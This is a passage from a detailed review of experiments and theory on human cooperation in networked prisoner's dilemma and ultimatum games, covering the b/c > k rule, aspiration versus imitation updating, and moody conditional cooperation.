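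In the online experiment, cooperators whose neighbours all cooperated switched to defection 5.1% of the time if b/c exceeded k, and 14.1% of the time if it did not (p = 0.010). Defectors surrounded by defectors switched to cooperation about equally often in the two cases (17.4% and 15.7%). Rand and colleagues calculated that if players switch spontaneously 5.1% of the time in both directions, cooperation is favoured only when b/c exceeds 3.35 for two neighbours and 4.99 for four, though their formulas give 3.2 and 4.8. All three of their combinations with b/c above k exceed these thresholds.

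If cooperators had switched 14.1% of the time, as they did in the other conditions, the same formulas would have given thresholds of 4.7 and 6.6, and only the combination of a ratio of 6 with two neighbours would have exceeded its threshold. People presumably switched less often because cooperation was going well, so the low rate is partly a result of successful cooperation and can't fully explain it. Rand and colleagues similarly suggest that the German students may have switched so often because they correctly judged that the game was unfavourable to cooperation.

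For the lattice in Aragón, the formula gives a threshold above 5.67 once players switch spontaneously about 10% of the time. For Kirchkamp and Nagel's experiment, the threshold exceeds their ratio of 5 at a rate of about 6%. Both rates are lower than the 14.1% that Rand and colleagues measured in their unsuccessful conditions, so spontaneous switching could plausibly explain both exceptions. But if ordinary rates of switching can stop the rule from holding, b/c > k is not enough to predict what a group of people will do.

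The difference between the two switching rates also affects which of the three questions the experiment answers. The data show that people cooperate more with fixed than with shuffled neighbours, at least under these conditions. They don't show selection favouring cooperation in the theorists' sense, which is that payoffs make it more common than it would be by chance. Suppose that players copied random neighbours, ignoring payoffs, and otherwise switched at the rates measured for b/c > k. Copying at random leaves the share of cooperators unchanged on average, so the share would settle where the spontaneous switches balance, at 17.4/(17.4 + 5.1), or 77%. In the last round, only 53% of players cooperated. This calculation is crude, because payoffs surely influenced the switching rates too.

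### Breaking even and repeated play

The derivation of b/c > k assumes that people copy successful neighbours, but Rand and colleagues point out that the condition might matter to people for a simpler reason. A cooperator with exactly one cooperating neighbour earns b − kc, which is positive if b/c > k. With c = 10 and four neighbours, such a player gains 20 points if b = 60, earns nothing if b = 40, and loses 20 points if b = 20. People who are willing to cooperate as long as they don't end up worse off than if everyone defected would continue when b = 60 and might give up when b = 20.

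This explanation does not depend on copying or on a particular group size. In the weak prisoner's dilemma, cooperators lose nothing by meeting defectors, so they never do worse than they would if everyone defected. If breaking even were enough, cooperation should have been stable in the earlier experiments in Leganés and Aragón, where people played this game, but it fell in both. People may still care about breaking even, though something else must have mattered as well.

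Repeated play is a more serious alternative explanation. Fixed neighbours meet again, so a player who cooperates now may be rewarded later, and economists have long known that this sustains cooperation between pairs. Shuffling removes both the clusters and the chance of being rewarded by the same people, so experimenters cannot use a shuffled control to distinguish between the two explanations.

Rand and colleagues reply that cooperation fell in the earlier experiments, and in their own conditions with b/c at or below k, even though people met the same neighbours repeatedly there too. Repetition alone is therefore not enough to sustain cooperation. It may still have contributed when b/c was higher, because the rewards from reciprocity also depend on b, c and k.

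Suppose that people cooperate with a probability equal to the share of their neighbours who cooperated in the previous round. A player with k neighbours pays kc to cooperate. This raises each neighbour's probability of cooperating in the next round by 1/k, because the player is one of that neighbour's k neighbours. The expected gain is b/k from each neighbour, or b in total. The player therefore expects to recover more than kc by the next round if b > kc, which is the same condition, b/c > k. Gains in later rounds would lower the threshold, and neighbours who respond less strongly would raise it. In this calculation, no one copies a successful neighbour, and cooperators don't need to form clusters.

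Dercole, Della Rossa and Piccardi (2019), in *Direct reciprocity and model-predictive rationality explain network reciprocity over social ties*, developed a full model along these lines. They argue that the rule b/c > k appears to hold in experiments, but that its usual justification, that people copy neighbours who earn more, does not hold because copying a neighbour makes little sense when that neighbour has different neighbours. In their model, cooperators stop playing for a while with anyone who has exploited them before trying again. From time to time, each player estimates what cooperating and defecting would earn over the next few rounds and picks the better option.

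Cooperation takes over in this model if b/c is above a threshold that rises with the number of neighbours. Players must also reciprocate and look at least two rounds ahead. The model can't describe the 2014 experiments, because people there could not refuse to play with one neighbour while cooperating with another. But it shows that a condition similar to b/c > k can arise without imitation. Ezaki and Masuda (2017), in *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity*, found that learning from one's own payoffs can also reproduce the pattern.

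In all of these accounts, players do better when the benefit is high and they have few neighbours, so the success of the rule in the 2014 experiments supports each account about equally. To tell the accounts apart, an experimenter would have to find cases where their predictions differ.

### Later tests of the rule

*Do people imitate when making decisions?* (Grujić and Lenaerts, 2020) happens to provide such a case. Grujić and Lenaerts had 144 people, mostly students in Brussels, play 50 rounds in groups of 16 on a four-by-four lattice. For each neighbour, a player earned 5 points if both cooperated, 6 for defecting against a cooperator, 1 if both defected and 0 for cooperating with a defector. This is a donation game with b = 5 and c = 1, plus 1 point per neighbour. They chose these payoffs so that b/c would exceed the number of neighbours. Based on the 2014 results, they expected 45% to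 60% of players to cooperate.

Cooperation started at about 50% and dropped to around 30% within ten rounds. Defectors earned significantly more than cooperators, whether or not players could see their neighbours' earnings. Grujić and Lenaerts concluded that the b/c > k criterion may need revision and that b/c might have to exceed k by a larger margin.

The exact theory already includes such a margin. For 16 players with four neighbours each, b/c must exceed 7, so a ratio of 5 is well below the threshold, and weak-selection theory would predict the low cooperation. The break-even explanation fits the result less well. A cooperator with one cooperating neighbour earned 5 points on this lattice, compared with 4 if everyone defected, so people who only want to break even should have been willing to cooperate. The experiment had no shuffled control, so it cannot show whether keeping the same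 neighbours made a difference.

An experiment in China departed from the rule in the opposite direction. In 2018 Li, Jusup and colleagues, in *Punishment diminishes the benefits of network reciprocity in social dilemma experiments*, compared people on fixed rings with people whose neighbours were shuffled every round, over 50 rounds. With two shuffled neighbours, the median player cooperated 4% of the time, compared with 38% with two fixed neighbours and 9% with four. Cooperation among people with two fixed neighbours rose slowly after the first ten rounds.

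Li and colleagues presented this as confirming the 2014 result. It does confirm that fixed neighbours can matter, and the difference is larger than in either of the 2014 experiments, but the payoffs did not satisfy the condition b/c > k. A player who cooperated lost 1 point and gave the other person 3, while a player who defected gained 1 point and took 1 from the other. Choosing cooperation over defection therefore left a player 2 points worse off and the neighbour 4 points better off, so b/c was 2. Each player had two neighbours, so k was also 2.

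In the 2014 online experiment, cooperation declined when b/c was at or below k, including when players had two neighbours and the ratio was 2. If the threshold is sharp, this is hard to reconcile with the lasting cooperation that Li and colleagues found at b/c = k. Reciprocity over many rounds could explain their result, since gains in later rounds lower the ratio at which cooperating benefits a player. Their players also had 50 rounds to establish cooperation, instead of 15. However, Li and colleagues ran only two sessions per condition, and their significance tests treat players in the same session as independent, so the evidence is weaker than it appears from their very small p-values.

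The closest thing to a replication of the Yale experiment is a study of personality, *How group composition affects cooperation in fixed networks*. Testori, Hoyle and Eisenbarth (2019) used the same ring, ratio of 6 and number of rounds (50) with 190 students in Southampton. They tested whether people who score high on psychopathic traits, such as fearlessness and lack of empathy, reduce cooperation in their group. Some groups had no high scorers, while in others they made up about a fifth or about half of the players. All the groups had fixed neighbours.

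The groups without high scorers cooperated most overall, and significantly more than those in which half the players scored high. But their cooperation fell in the second half of the game, while it stayed stable in the groups with some high scorers. Testori and colleagues suggest that cooperation in the less cooperative groups was already too low to fall much further. They also suspect an end-of-game effect, since players knew from the start how many rounds there would be.

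They cite larger groups in the original experiment, with 24 people on the fixed rings, as another possible reason. This is a mistake, because the groups of 24 were in the online experiment. The Yale groups had about eight people in both conditions, much like their own. The groups without high scorers had five to nine members. For groups of six or more, the exact threshold is at most 4, so a ratio of 6 was enough. For groups of five, the threshold is exactly 6, which the ratio equalled but did not exceed, so the smallest groups did not meet the condition. The study shows that a stable trend is not the same as a high level of cooperation, and that even the most favourable combination from 2014 does not guarantee stability.

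### Fair-minded people in well-connected positions

None of these later experiments used a network with hubs. Han, Ma and colleagues (2025) used one in *Coordination of network heterogeneity and individual preferences promotes collective fairness*, but they studied fairness instead of cooperation. Ángel Sánchez, who had helped run the experiments in Leganés and Aragón, co-wrote the paper. Participants played the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers part of 100 points to a responder. If the responder accepts, they divide the points as proposed, and if not, both get nothing. Responders who care only about points should accept any positive offer, but many people reject offers they consider unfair.

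Han and colleagues recruited 384 students and divided them into groups of 48, half proposers and half responders. In every round, each proposer made one offer to all their partners, and each responder set one minimum for all of theirs. In most groups, people first played 30 rounds with partners who changed every round. The researchers then picked out the six responders with the highest minimums, whom they called leaders. For another 30 rounds, everyone had fixed partners on one of three networks:

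| Condition | Responders' partners | Leaders' positions | Leaders' share of all links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4 each | Random | 1/4 |
| Peripheral | 7 for six responders, 3 for the rest | 3 partners each, close together | 3/16 |
| Central | 7 for six responders, 3 for the rest | 7 partners each | 7/16 |

Offers were highest in the central condition, where they averaged 47.9 points over the last ten rounds, close to an even split. They were lowest on the regular network.

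The mechanism depends on proposers seeking to earn more, and has little to do with clusters of people who help one another. More than 90% of proposers chose offers close to the one that would have earned them the most, given their partners' minimums in the previous round. Suppose that leaders insist on 40 points and other responders on 20, roughly the averages in the first stage. A proposer with four partners, one of them a leader, can offer 20, lose the leader and keep 80 points from each of the other three, for a total of 240. Offering 40 also earns 240, because the proposer keeps 60 points from all four. If two of the four are leaders, offering 20 earns only 160, while offering 40 still earns 240. Leaders can therefore change a proposer's best choice if they make up more than a quarter of that proposer's partners. With seven partners each, leaders have far more than a quarter of all links.

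Other responders then raised their minimums, because they could do this without losing offers. When partners changed every round, leaders earned less than other responders because they rarely met a proposer again after rejecting an offer. Leaders earned more when partners were fixed.

The design does not fully separate the effect of the network from that of the leaders' positions, because no group had leaders in random positions on the uneven network. Offers were also higher in the peripheral condition than on the regular network, although leaders had fewer links in the peripheral condition. Han and colleagues' simplified model predicts low offers in that condition. The mismatch may have arisen because the peripheral leaders were close together on the network, so some proposers would have had several of them as partners.

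In another condition, people had fixed partners throughout, first on the regular network and then on the uneven one with leaders in the centre. Average offers in the last ten rounds were 46.9 points on the regular network and 49.5 on the uneven one. The increase is small, and experience may account for part of it, since the regular network always came first. Each condition had only two groups.

Han and colleagues expect the same mechanism to raise cooperation if people can punish defectors, because punishing someone, like rejecting an unfair offer, means paying to make them worse off. The Chinese ring experiment is a reason for caution. Li and colleagues also let some players pay 1 point to take 4 from each neighbour. The median player with two fixed neighbours cooperated 37% of the time with this option and 38% without it, and median earnings were 0.58 points per round with it and 1.52 without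 it. But everyone on those rings had the same number of neighbours, so no punisher could influence more people than anyone else.

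## 2015: a rule under which every regular graph favours the same strategy

By 2015 most experimenters had found that networks made little difference to cooperation, while much of the theory, which assumed that people imitate one another, implied that they should matter. Jinming Du, Bin Wu and Long Wang saw the experiments as a clue to how people update their strategies. They argued that if networks leave cooperation unchanged, researchers should look for update rules under which networks have no effect in theory either. They found one such rule, aspiration updating, which under weak selection favours the same strategy on every regular graph as in a well-mixed population.

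### The rule and its condition

In their model, a randomly chosen player plays all k neighbours and earns an average of π per neighbour. The player then switches to the other strategy with probability

1/(1 + exp[−ω(α − π)]).

Here α is the aspiration level, the payoff the player hopes for, and ω is the selection intensity (w in earlier formulas). If α = 5 and ω = 0.1, a player who averages 2 points switches with a probability of 57%, and one who averages 8 points switches with a probability of 43%. At ω = 0, every player switches with a probability of 50%.

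With a, b, c and d as the entries of the payoff matrix, strategy A is favoured exactly when

a + b > c + d.

The structure coefficient σ is therefore 1 for any degree, population size or aspiration level. In games where each strategy is the best reply to itself, such as the stag hunt, this condition favours the strategy that game theorists call risk-dominant.

Aspiration updating differs from imitation even in a well-mixed population of N players, where the imitation rules have σ = (N − 2)/N. In a stag hunt with a = 5, b = 0, c = 3 and d = 1, aspiration updating favours A in a population of any size, because a + b = 5 is greater than c + d = 4. In the same game, imitation in a population of six has σ = 2/3 and favours B.

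Du, Wu and Wang solved the well-mixed case exactly and used pair approximation for regular graphs. They also ran simulations at ω = 0.01 on several graphs of eight or nine players, including a ring, a lattice and a star, and on random graphs of 10, 50 and 100 players. On every graph, the boundary between games favouring A and games favouring B matched the prediction for σ = 1.

The simulations on a ring of eight players clearly distinguish the two rules, because death-birth updating would give σ = 2 there. They distinguish the rules less clearly on the lattice of nine players with four neighbours each, where death-birth updating would give σ = 1.07, which is close to 1.

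### Why the network drops out

In 2021 Zhou and colleagues gave an exact argument for this result in the limit of weak selection, without pair approximation. The argument also covers networks where players differ in their number of neighbours.

The argument starts at ω = 0, where each player who gets a chance to update switches strategy with probability 1/2, independently of the other players. In the long run, every combination of strategies across the network is equally likely. On average, half of a player's neighbours use A, whichever strategy the player uses, so the assortment is zero. A player therefore earns an average of (a + b)/2 per neighbour when using A and (c + d)/2 when using B.

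Weak selection adds a small bias, which one can calculate from these averages. To first order in ω, a player using A switches with probability 1/2 + ω[α − (a + b)/2]/4, and a player using B with probability 1/2 + ω[α − (c + d)/2]/4. The share of time a player spends on A is the probability of switching from B to A, divided by the sum of the two probabilities. To first order, this gives an abundance of

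1/2 + ω(a + b − c − d)/16.

The aspiration level α does not affect which strategy is favoured, because raising it increases the rate at which players abandon each strategy by the same amount. The graph's degree does not matter either, because the average payoff against neighbours who play each strategy with probability 1/2 is the same with two neighbours as with eight.

Copying creates clusters of players with the same strategy even at ω = 0, whereas aspiration updating scatters strategies because players can switch to one that none of their neighbours uses.

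The argument also applies when neighbours are shuffled. There are no clusters for shuffling to break up, so fixed and shuffled neighbours give the same abundance to first order.

A strategy's abundance is independent of the graph's degree only if players compare their average payoff with their aspiration level. Zhou and colleagues showed that the condition a + b > c + d also holds when players add up their payoffs, but the total from k neighbours is k times the average, and the deviation from one half is k times as large. In the donation game with a cost of 1 and ω = 0.01, defection is favoured under both methods, but averaging gives 49.9% cooperators on every regular graph, while adding up gives 49.5% with four neighbours and 49.0% with eight.

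### Players with different aspirations and different rules

People presumably differ in how much they want and how readily they change their minds. Under imitation rules, such differences can alter which strategy is favoured. Wu and Zhou (2018), in *Individualised aspiration dynamics*, proved that under aspiration updating on regular networks, differences in aspiration do not affect which strategy is favoured if selection is weak.

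The proof first shows that, under weak selection, whether A is favoured depends on a weighted sum of all the payoffs and all the players' aspirations. It then considers a game in which every payoff is the same. The two strategies differ only in name, so neither can be favoured, whatever the players aspire to. This is possible only if every aspiration has a weight of zero. These weights do not depend on the payoffs, so they are zero in every game.

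The theorem also covers games in larger groups. In a game for three, let a₀, a₁ and a₂ be what an A player earns when none, one or two of the others use A, and b₀, b₁ and b₂ what a B player earns in the same situations. When everyone responds to dissatisfaction in the same way, A is favoured if

a₀ + 2a₁ + a₂ > b₀ + 2b₁ + b₂.

The weights 1, 2 and 1 reflect how often two coin tosses produce zero, one or two heads. Wu and Zhou estimated them from simulations of 100 players with randomly drawn aspirations. The estimates were between 0.96 and 1.04 for the outer weights and between 1.95 and 2.05 for the middle one, both on rings and in well-mixed populations.

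The result can fail under strong selection, as an example in the paper shows. Suppose half of 100 players have aspirations no payoff can satisfy, and the other half are satisfied with any payoff. The dissatisfied players switch strategies at every opportunity, so on average 25 of them cooperate. The satisfied players keep the strategy they started with. If 10 of them started as cooperators, 35% of the population cooperates in the long run, and if 40 did, 65% does. The game's payoffs don't affect either figure.

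In *Simple property of heterogeneous aspiration dynamics*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2018) studied players who respond differently to the same dissatisfaction. Some use the usual switching function, and others use 1/(1 + 10 exp[−ω(α − π)]), which describes someone reluctant to change. At ω = 0, a reluctant player switches with probability 1/11. When a network contains both kinds of player, a strategy's abundance under weak selection is the average of its abundances with each kind alone, weighted by the number of players of each kind.

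In the donation game with a cost of 1 and ω = 0.01, the formula gives 49.88% cooperators if everyone uses the usual function, 49.77% if everyone is reluctant, and 49.82% for an even mixture. The share is further from one half when players are reluctant because payoffs change their low switching rate by a larger proportion. Mixing the two kinds of player cannot change which strategy is favoured, because the same strategy is favoured under each kind alone. Mixing birth-death with death-birth updating, however, changes the condition for a strategy to be favoured.

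This averaging remained accurate well beyond weak selection in simulations of a five-player public goods game. The average was off by less than 0.2 percentage points for ω below 1 and less than 2 points for ω up to 9, both on a square lattice and in a well-mixed population.

What can change the favoured strategy is an aspiration that depends on the strategy in use. If players want α_A while using A and α_B while using B, Zhou and colleagues found in 2021 that A is favoured when

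a + b + 2(α_B − α_A) > c + d.

In the donation game, cooperation is then favoured if people want less when they cooperate than when they defect, by more than the cost per neighbour. For example, a cooperator who gives up 1 point per neighbour but wants 1.5 points less than a defector is more easily satisfied. This condition is also the same on every network.

### A ceiling for imitators

Without such a difference in aspirations, aspiration updating keeps cooperation below one half in the donation game when selection is weak. Among imitators in well-mixed populations, cooperation also cannot exceed one half in the long run, however strong selection is. *The Cooperation Ceiling* (Foster, Knight and Krapohl, 2026) proved this for a broad class of rules under which players respond to one another's payoffs. The theorem allows individuals to differ in what they contribute and earn, but it requires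 that every defector earns more than every cooperator whenever both are present, and that random mutations favour neither strategy.

The proof compares the actual process with one in which all payoffs are equal. With equal payoffs, cooperation and defection are interchangeable, so each has an average share of one half. Compared with that process, the actual payoffs never make a switch from defection to cooperation more likely or the reverse switch less likely. Under copying, having more cooperators at one time also does not lead to having fewer later. The bias towards defection therefore can't raise cooperation indirectly, and the long-run share of cooperators stays at or below one half.

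The ceiling applies even when cooperating raises a player's own payoff. For example, suppose eight people in a public goods game can each contribute 1 unit, and the total is multiplied by 12 and shared equally. If four contribute, everyone receives 6 units, leaving contributors with 5 and defectors with 6. A defector who contributed instead would have 6.5. But contributors who compare themselves with defectors see that defectors have more and tend to copy them, although this lowers their own payoff.

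Cooperation under aspiration updating can exceed the ceiling in such a game, because players judge only their own payoffs, and contributing raises these. Foster and colleagues calculated long-run cooperation in groups of two to eight for many combinations of parameters. Under the two imitation rules they tested, cooperation did not exceed one half in any of 28,000 combinations. Under aspiration updating, it exceeded one half in 90% of cases where the multiplier was larger than the group size, so that contributing raised the contributor's own payoff. (The other 10% presumably had a selection intensity of zero, one of the ten values they used.) It never exceeded one half when the multiplier was smaller than the group size, which makes the game a real dilemma. In simulations with 100 players, cooperation under aspiration updating exceeded one half only slightly, even when contributing raised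 the contributor's own payoff.

The theorem does not hold on networks. On a network, a cooperator in a cluster can earn more than a defector elsewhere, and death-birth updating can favour cooperation even in a donation game.

### Predictions for the 2012 and 2014 payoffs

In a donation game with benefit b and cost c, the four matrix entries are b − c, −c, b and 0. The sum of the first two minus the sum of the last two is −2c. The benefit cancels because, on average, half of a player's neighbours cooperate whatever the player does. Aspiration updating therefore favours defection at any benefit, while death-birth updating on a large graph favours cooperation once b/c exceeds k.

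Only experiments in which the two rules favour different strategies can distinguish between them. The Leganés experiment cannot, because both rules favour defection there. The table compares two experiments in which the rules favour different strategies. It uses the value of σ for each population size, counting each Yale group as eight players.

| | Aragón lattice, 2012 | Yale rings, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
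| Matrix entries a, b, c, d | 7, 0, 10, 0 | 50, −10, 60, 0 |
| Neighbours | 4 | 2 |
| Aspiration updating | 7 < 10, defection | 40 < 60, defection |
| Death-birth updating | 11.6 > 10, cooperation | 90 > 60, cooperation |
| Cooperation with fixed neighbours | 37% on average, about 30% at the end | About 76% in the second half |
| Cooperation with shuffled neighbours | 29% on average | About 58% in the second half |

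In Aragón, people mostly defected, as aspiration updating predicts. On the Yale rings, people with fixed neighbours mostly cooperated, as death-birth updating predicts. Cooperation at Yale also differed between fixed and shuffled neighbours, a difference that aspiration updating does not produce under weak selection. Both Yale results fit imitation better than aspiration updating, although reciprocity between fixed neighbours could explain them without either rule.

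The 58% among shuffled players at Yale fits neither theory, since imitation also favours defection when neighbours change every round. But both theories describe long-run averages, and cooperation in those groups was still declining. Many people start by cooperating for reasons outside these models, and 50 rounds may be too few for that to wear off.

A rule between the two comes closer to matching both experiments. Kroumi (2020), in *Aspiration can promote cooperation in well-mixed populations as in regular graphs*, assumed that players check their own payoffs first, as under aspiration updating. If they decide to change, they don't simply switch but copy a neighbour, preferring successful ones. The number of neighbours then matters again. If cooperators and defectors have the same aspirations, Kroumi's condition for cooperation to be more successful than defection in a large population becomes,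 in the donation game,

b/c > 3k/2.

The threshold is higher than under death-birth updating because the cost of cooperating makes cooperators both less likely to be copied and more likely to reconsider their strategy.

With the Aragón payoffs and four neighbours, Kroumi's condition narrowly favours defection (98 against 100, after multiplying out). On a large ring with two neighbours, the threshold is 3, so the Yale ratio of 6 favours cooperation. On a ring of only eight players, the exact formula raises the threshold to 6.3, slightly above that ratio. Kroumi's rule shows that the invariance is easily lost once dissatisfied players look at others, but it does not resolve the conflict between the two experiments.

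### Does aspiration explain the null results?

Du, Wu and Wang suggested that people may use aspiration updating, because it leaves cooperation unchanged across networks, as in the experiments. The theorem supports this less than it seems to, because it identifies the favoured strategy in a limit where both strategies have an abundance close to one half, whereas people in most of the experiments without a network effect ended up cooperating 20% to 40% of the time.

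With the Aragón payoffs, the first-order formula gives a cooperation level of 1/2 − 3ω/16, which equals the observed average of 36.8% when the selection strength ω is 0.7. At that strength, players who aspired to 5 points would switch strategy 97% of the time after earning nothing and 3% of the time after earning 10 points. The formula cannot be trusted there because it depends on players switching with probability close to 1/2 whatever they earn.

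Under strong selection, the number of neighbours can affect the level of cooperation even if players average their payoffs. A donation game with b = 3 and c = 1 is a solvable example. Suppose players switch strategies exactly when their average payoff is below 1. The population is large, and everyone who updates has just played with newly drawn neighbours. Let x be the share of cooperators.

With two neighbours, defectors are dissatisfied only if both neighbours defect, which has probability (1 − x)². Cooperators are dissatisfied unless both cooperate, which has probability 1 − x². The share of cooperators stops changing when equally many players switch in each direction:

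(1 − x)(1 − x)² = x(1 − x²).

The solution is x = 1/3. With four neighbours, the same reasoning gives 1/√7, or 38%. Averaging over more neighbours makes very high and very low payoffs rarer, which changes how often each kind of player falls short of the target.

These levels are close to the observed ones, and a difference of five percentage points between networks would have been hard to detect in the experiments. Aspiration updating with strong selection might therefore approximately explain the null results, but the theorem does not establish this because it concerns weak selection. Unless selection is weak, the levels also depend on the aspiration level. Foster and colleagues note earlier work in which high aspirations kept cooperation near one half while low ones let defectors dominate. A researcher who can choose both the aspiration level and the selection intensity can match many levels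 of cooperation.

Du, Wu and Wang also simulated stronger selection on graphs of about eight players. In both games they tried, the favoured strategy stayed the same on each graph. This supports the prediction about which strategy is favoured, but two games on such small graphs provide little evidence about levels of cooperation in general.

They also asked whether other rules would favour the same strategy on every regular graph. Pairwise comparison and birth-death updating already do so in the donation game, where both favour defection. If the only fact to explain is that networks did not make cooperation the favoured strategy, these rules explain it as well as aspiration does.

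Models based on observed behaviour can also reproduce the cooperation levels. *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016) fitted the Aragón data with a model in which players weigh their own interest against conforming to a norm. *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks* (2014) proposed learning as the explanation instead.

One rival account came before the data. *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) assumed a population of steady cooperators, steady defectors and moody conditional cooperators. Moody conditional cooperators cooperate more when more of their neighbours did in the previous round, but mainly if they also cooperated in that round themselves. With this mixture, the level of cooperation was the same on very different networks and in a well-mixed population. Gracia-Lázaro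 and colleagues designed the Aragón experiment partly to test such a prediction, and found similar levels of cooperation on their two networks. Researchers matched aspiration updating to the null results only afterwards, so its agreement with them is weaker evidence.

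## 2010 to 2025: which rule people follow

In theory, whether a network favours cooperation can depend on the update rule, so predicting what people will do on a network requires knowing how they revise their choices. Several rules can produce the same overall level of cooperation, so researchers can learn little about the rule from that level. They have instead studied individual decisions, relating what players did in one round to what they had just done, seen and earned.

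### Imitation with many random choices

Traulsen and colleagues analysed 5,760 decisions by the German students who had fixed neighbours. They first tested the rule from Nowak and May's simulations, which is to copy whoever earned the most. At the start, 38% of choices disagreed with this rule. That share shrank by about 4% per round, to roughly 16% at the end.

With only two options, a random choice agrees with any rule half the time. Traulsen and colleagues therefore assumed that random choices were twice as common as choices that disagreed with the rule, which makes 76% of the early choices and 31% of the last ones random. Simulated players who chose at random this often cooperated about equally whether their neighbours were fixed or shuffled, because the random choices broke up clusters of cooperators.

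Some of the students' decisions could not have been imitation. Cooperators whose four neighbours had all cooperated switched to defection 28% of the time, although this situation arose only 45 times. Defectors surrounded by defectors switched to cooperation 25% of the time, in 1,400 cases.

Students were more likely to switch if the most successful of the neighbours who had chosen differently had earned more. Traulsen and colleagues fitted the formula for pairwise comparison and estimated a selection intensity of 1.2, with payoffs in euros. At this intensity, a student switches with a probability of 50% if that neighbour earned the same, 62% if they earned 40 cents more, and 77% if they earned a euro more. Traulsen and colleagues warned that results for weak selection may not apply when selection is this strong.

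### Copying or just defecting

*Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* (Grujić, Röhl and colleagues, 2012), a reanalysis, made the case for imitation look weaker. Defectors were almost always the best-paid players in a neighbourhood, so anyone who defected for any reason seemed to be copying them. In the fitted model, nearly all cooperation comes from random choices. Half of these are cooperative, so the model gives 38% cooperation at first and 16% at the end. Its average of 25% is close to the observed 27%, but the model doesn't explain why anyone cooperates.

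To separate copying from coincidence, the reanalysis kept each student's sequence of choices but assigned the students random neighbours, repeating this 10,000 times. Students could not have copied these random neighbours, so any agreement with the rule in the reshuffled data is coincidence. In the real data, about 75% of choices matched the best-paid neighbour's, a rate higher than in the reshuffled data by a small but statistically significant amount.

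Grujić and colleagues had run the same test in Leganés in 2010. More than 70% of choices matched the best-paid neighbour's, but about as many did after reshuffling, and the difference was not significant. In a questionnaire after the game, no student reported copying the most successful neighbour. Members of the German, Leganés and Aragón teams later wrote a joint paper with the phrase "payoff irrelevance" in its title.

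The link between payoff gaps and switching in the German data doesn't prove that students compared payoffs, because payoffs also reflect what the neighbours did. If a cooperator's most successful defecting neighbour earns €1.00, the cooperator trails by 70 cents with one cooperating neighbour and by only 10 cents with three. A student who stops cooperating when few neighbours cooperate would switch more often in the first case, even without looking at anyone's earnings.

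The reanalysis also examined the groups with shuffled neighbours, which the original study of decisions had left out. Students in these groups responded to payoff gaps the same way as students with fixed neighbours and experimented about as often. This supports theorists who use one update rule for both conditions. But when Grujić and colleagues simulated the fitted rules, fixed neighbours made no difference, even on much larger lattices. Fixed neighbours mattered only when players always copied the best-paid neighbour and never experimented.

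### Moody conditional cooperation

If people don't copy success, they may respond to what their neighbours do. Economists already knew that many people in public goods games are conditional cooperators, who contribute more when others do. In Leganés, Grujić and colleagues found that this response depended on the player's own choice in the previous round. Students who had just cooperated were more likely to do so again if many neighbours had cooperated. Students who had just defected seldom cooperated, and did so slightly less often when more neighbours had cooperated. Grujić and colleagues called the previous choice a mood and the behaviour moody conditional cooperation.

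The pattern was clearest the second time students played with fixed neighbours. Those who had cooperated were more likely than not to cooperate again if at least three of their eight neighbours had also cooperated.

Not everyone behaved this way. The table shows how many of the 169 students fell into each category. "Mostly" means more than two thirds of the time, whatever the neighbours did.

| | Fixed neighbours | Shuffled neighbours | Fixed again |
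|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperated | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Mostly cooperated | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Moody conditional cooperators | 125 | 92 | 91 |
| Mostly defected | 26 | 36 | 36 |
| Always defected | 15 | 38 | 33 |

Differences between people can make a population look moody even if nobody responds to anything. Suppose half the players cooperate 60% of the time and the other half 10%, at random. Someone who has just cooperated probably belongs to the first half, so the chance of cooperating again is 53%, compared with 25% after defecting. But such differences cannot explain why the number of cooperating neighbours mattered. When Grujić and colleagues reshuffled the students' positions, the effect of the neighbours disappeared.

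They also considered whether students cooperated until someone disappointed them and then defected for good. If so, students who had just cooperated should have become less likely to cooperate again as the game went on. A comparison of the first and last 20 rounds with fixed neighbours showed no such decline.

The reanalysis of the German data also found that cooperation rose with the number of cooperating neighbours after a student had cooperated, and fell with that number after a student had defected. In an analysis that ignored the student's own previous choice, these two effects cancelled, so the number of cooperating neighbours did not predict cooperation.

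The experiments gave different results when neighbours changed. In the shuffled phase in Leganés, moody conditional cooperators who had just cooperated became less likely to do so again as more neighbours cooperated. Grujić and colleagues inferred that the usual pattern came from reciprocity, which is pointless when one will probably not meet the same people in the next round. But German students with shuffled neighbours were as moody as those with fixed ones, so reciprocity towards particular people cannot be the whole explanation. Experience may explain the difference, since the students in Leganés had already played 47 rounds with fixed neighbours.

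### Equal cooperation on any network

*Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* simulates how people like those in the experiments would play on other networks. The population contains players who cooperate 80% of the time, players who cooperate 20% of the time, and moody conditional cooperators.

Let x be the share of a player's neighbours who cooperated in the previous round. With values based on the Leganés data, a moody conditional cooperator cooperates with probability 0.38 + 0.62x after cooperating and 0.15 − 0.10x after defecting. If P is the probability that such a player cooperates in one round, the probability in the next round is

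(0.38 + 0.62x)P + (0.15 − 0.10x)(1 − P).

Setting this equal to P gives the long-run value,

P = (0.15 − 0.10x)/(0.77 − 0.72x).

The population's overall level of cooperation follows from the mixture of types. For the mixture in the last phase in Leganés (5% cooperators, 41% defectors and 54% moody conditional cooperators), it is

x = 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.41 × 0.2 + 0.54P.

Together, the two equations give P = 21% and x = 24%, near the level at which cooperation settled in Leganés. Neither equation includes the number of neighbours. Someone with two neighbours sees the same share of cooperators, on average, as someone with twenty, so they behave alike.

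The calculation ignores the fact that neighbours who respond to one another become slightly alike. To check whether this matters, the researchers simulated 10,000 players on a lattice, a random graph and a scale-free network. The level of cooperation was practically the same on all three and matched the calculation for a well-mixed population. The network affected how payoffs were distributed among players, but this did not change their behaviour, since nobody in the model reacts to payoffs.

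The model's main limitation is that payoffs can influence cooperation only by changing the types or their probabilities, and the model doesn't explain how they do this. It predicts equal cooperation on two networks if people bring the same habits to both, but it cannot predict what happens to cooperation when b/c rises from 2 to 6.

Habits seem to vary between games. Montero-Porras, Lenaerts and colleagues (2022), in *Fast deliberation is related to unconditional behaviour in iterated Prisoners’ Dilemma experiments*, measured how players divided payoffs between themselves and others. In Leganés, 16% of students with fixed neighbours were close to purely selfish. Hardly any players were this selfish on the Brussels lattice that Grujić and Lenaerts used, where the payoffs were different and players had four neighbours instead of eight.

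### The share of cooperating neighbours or their number

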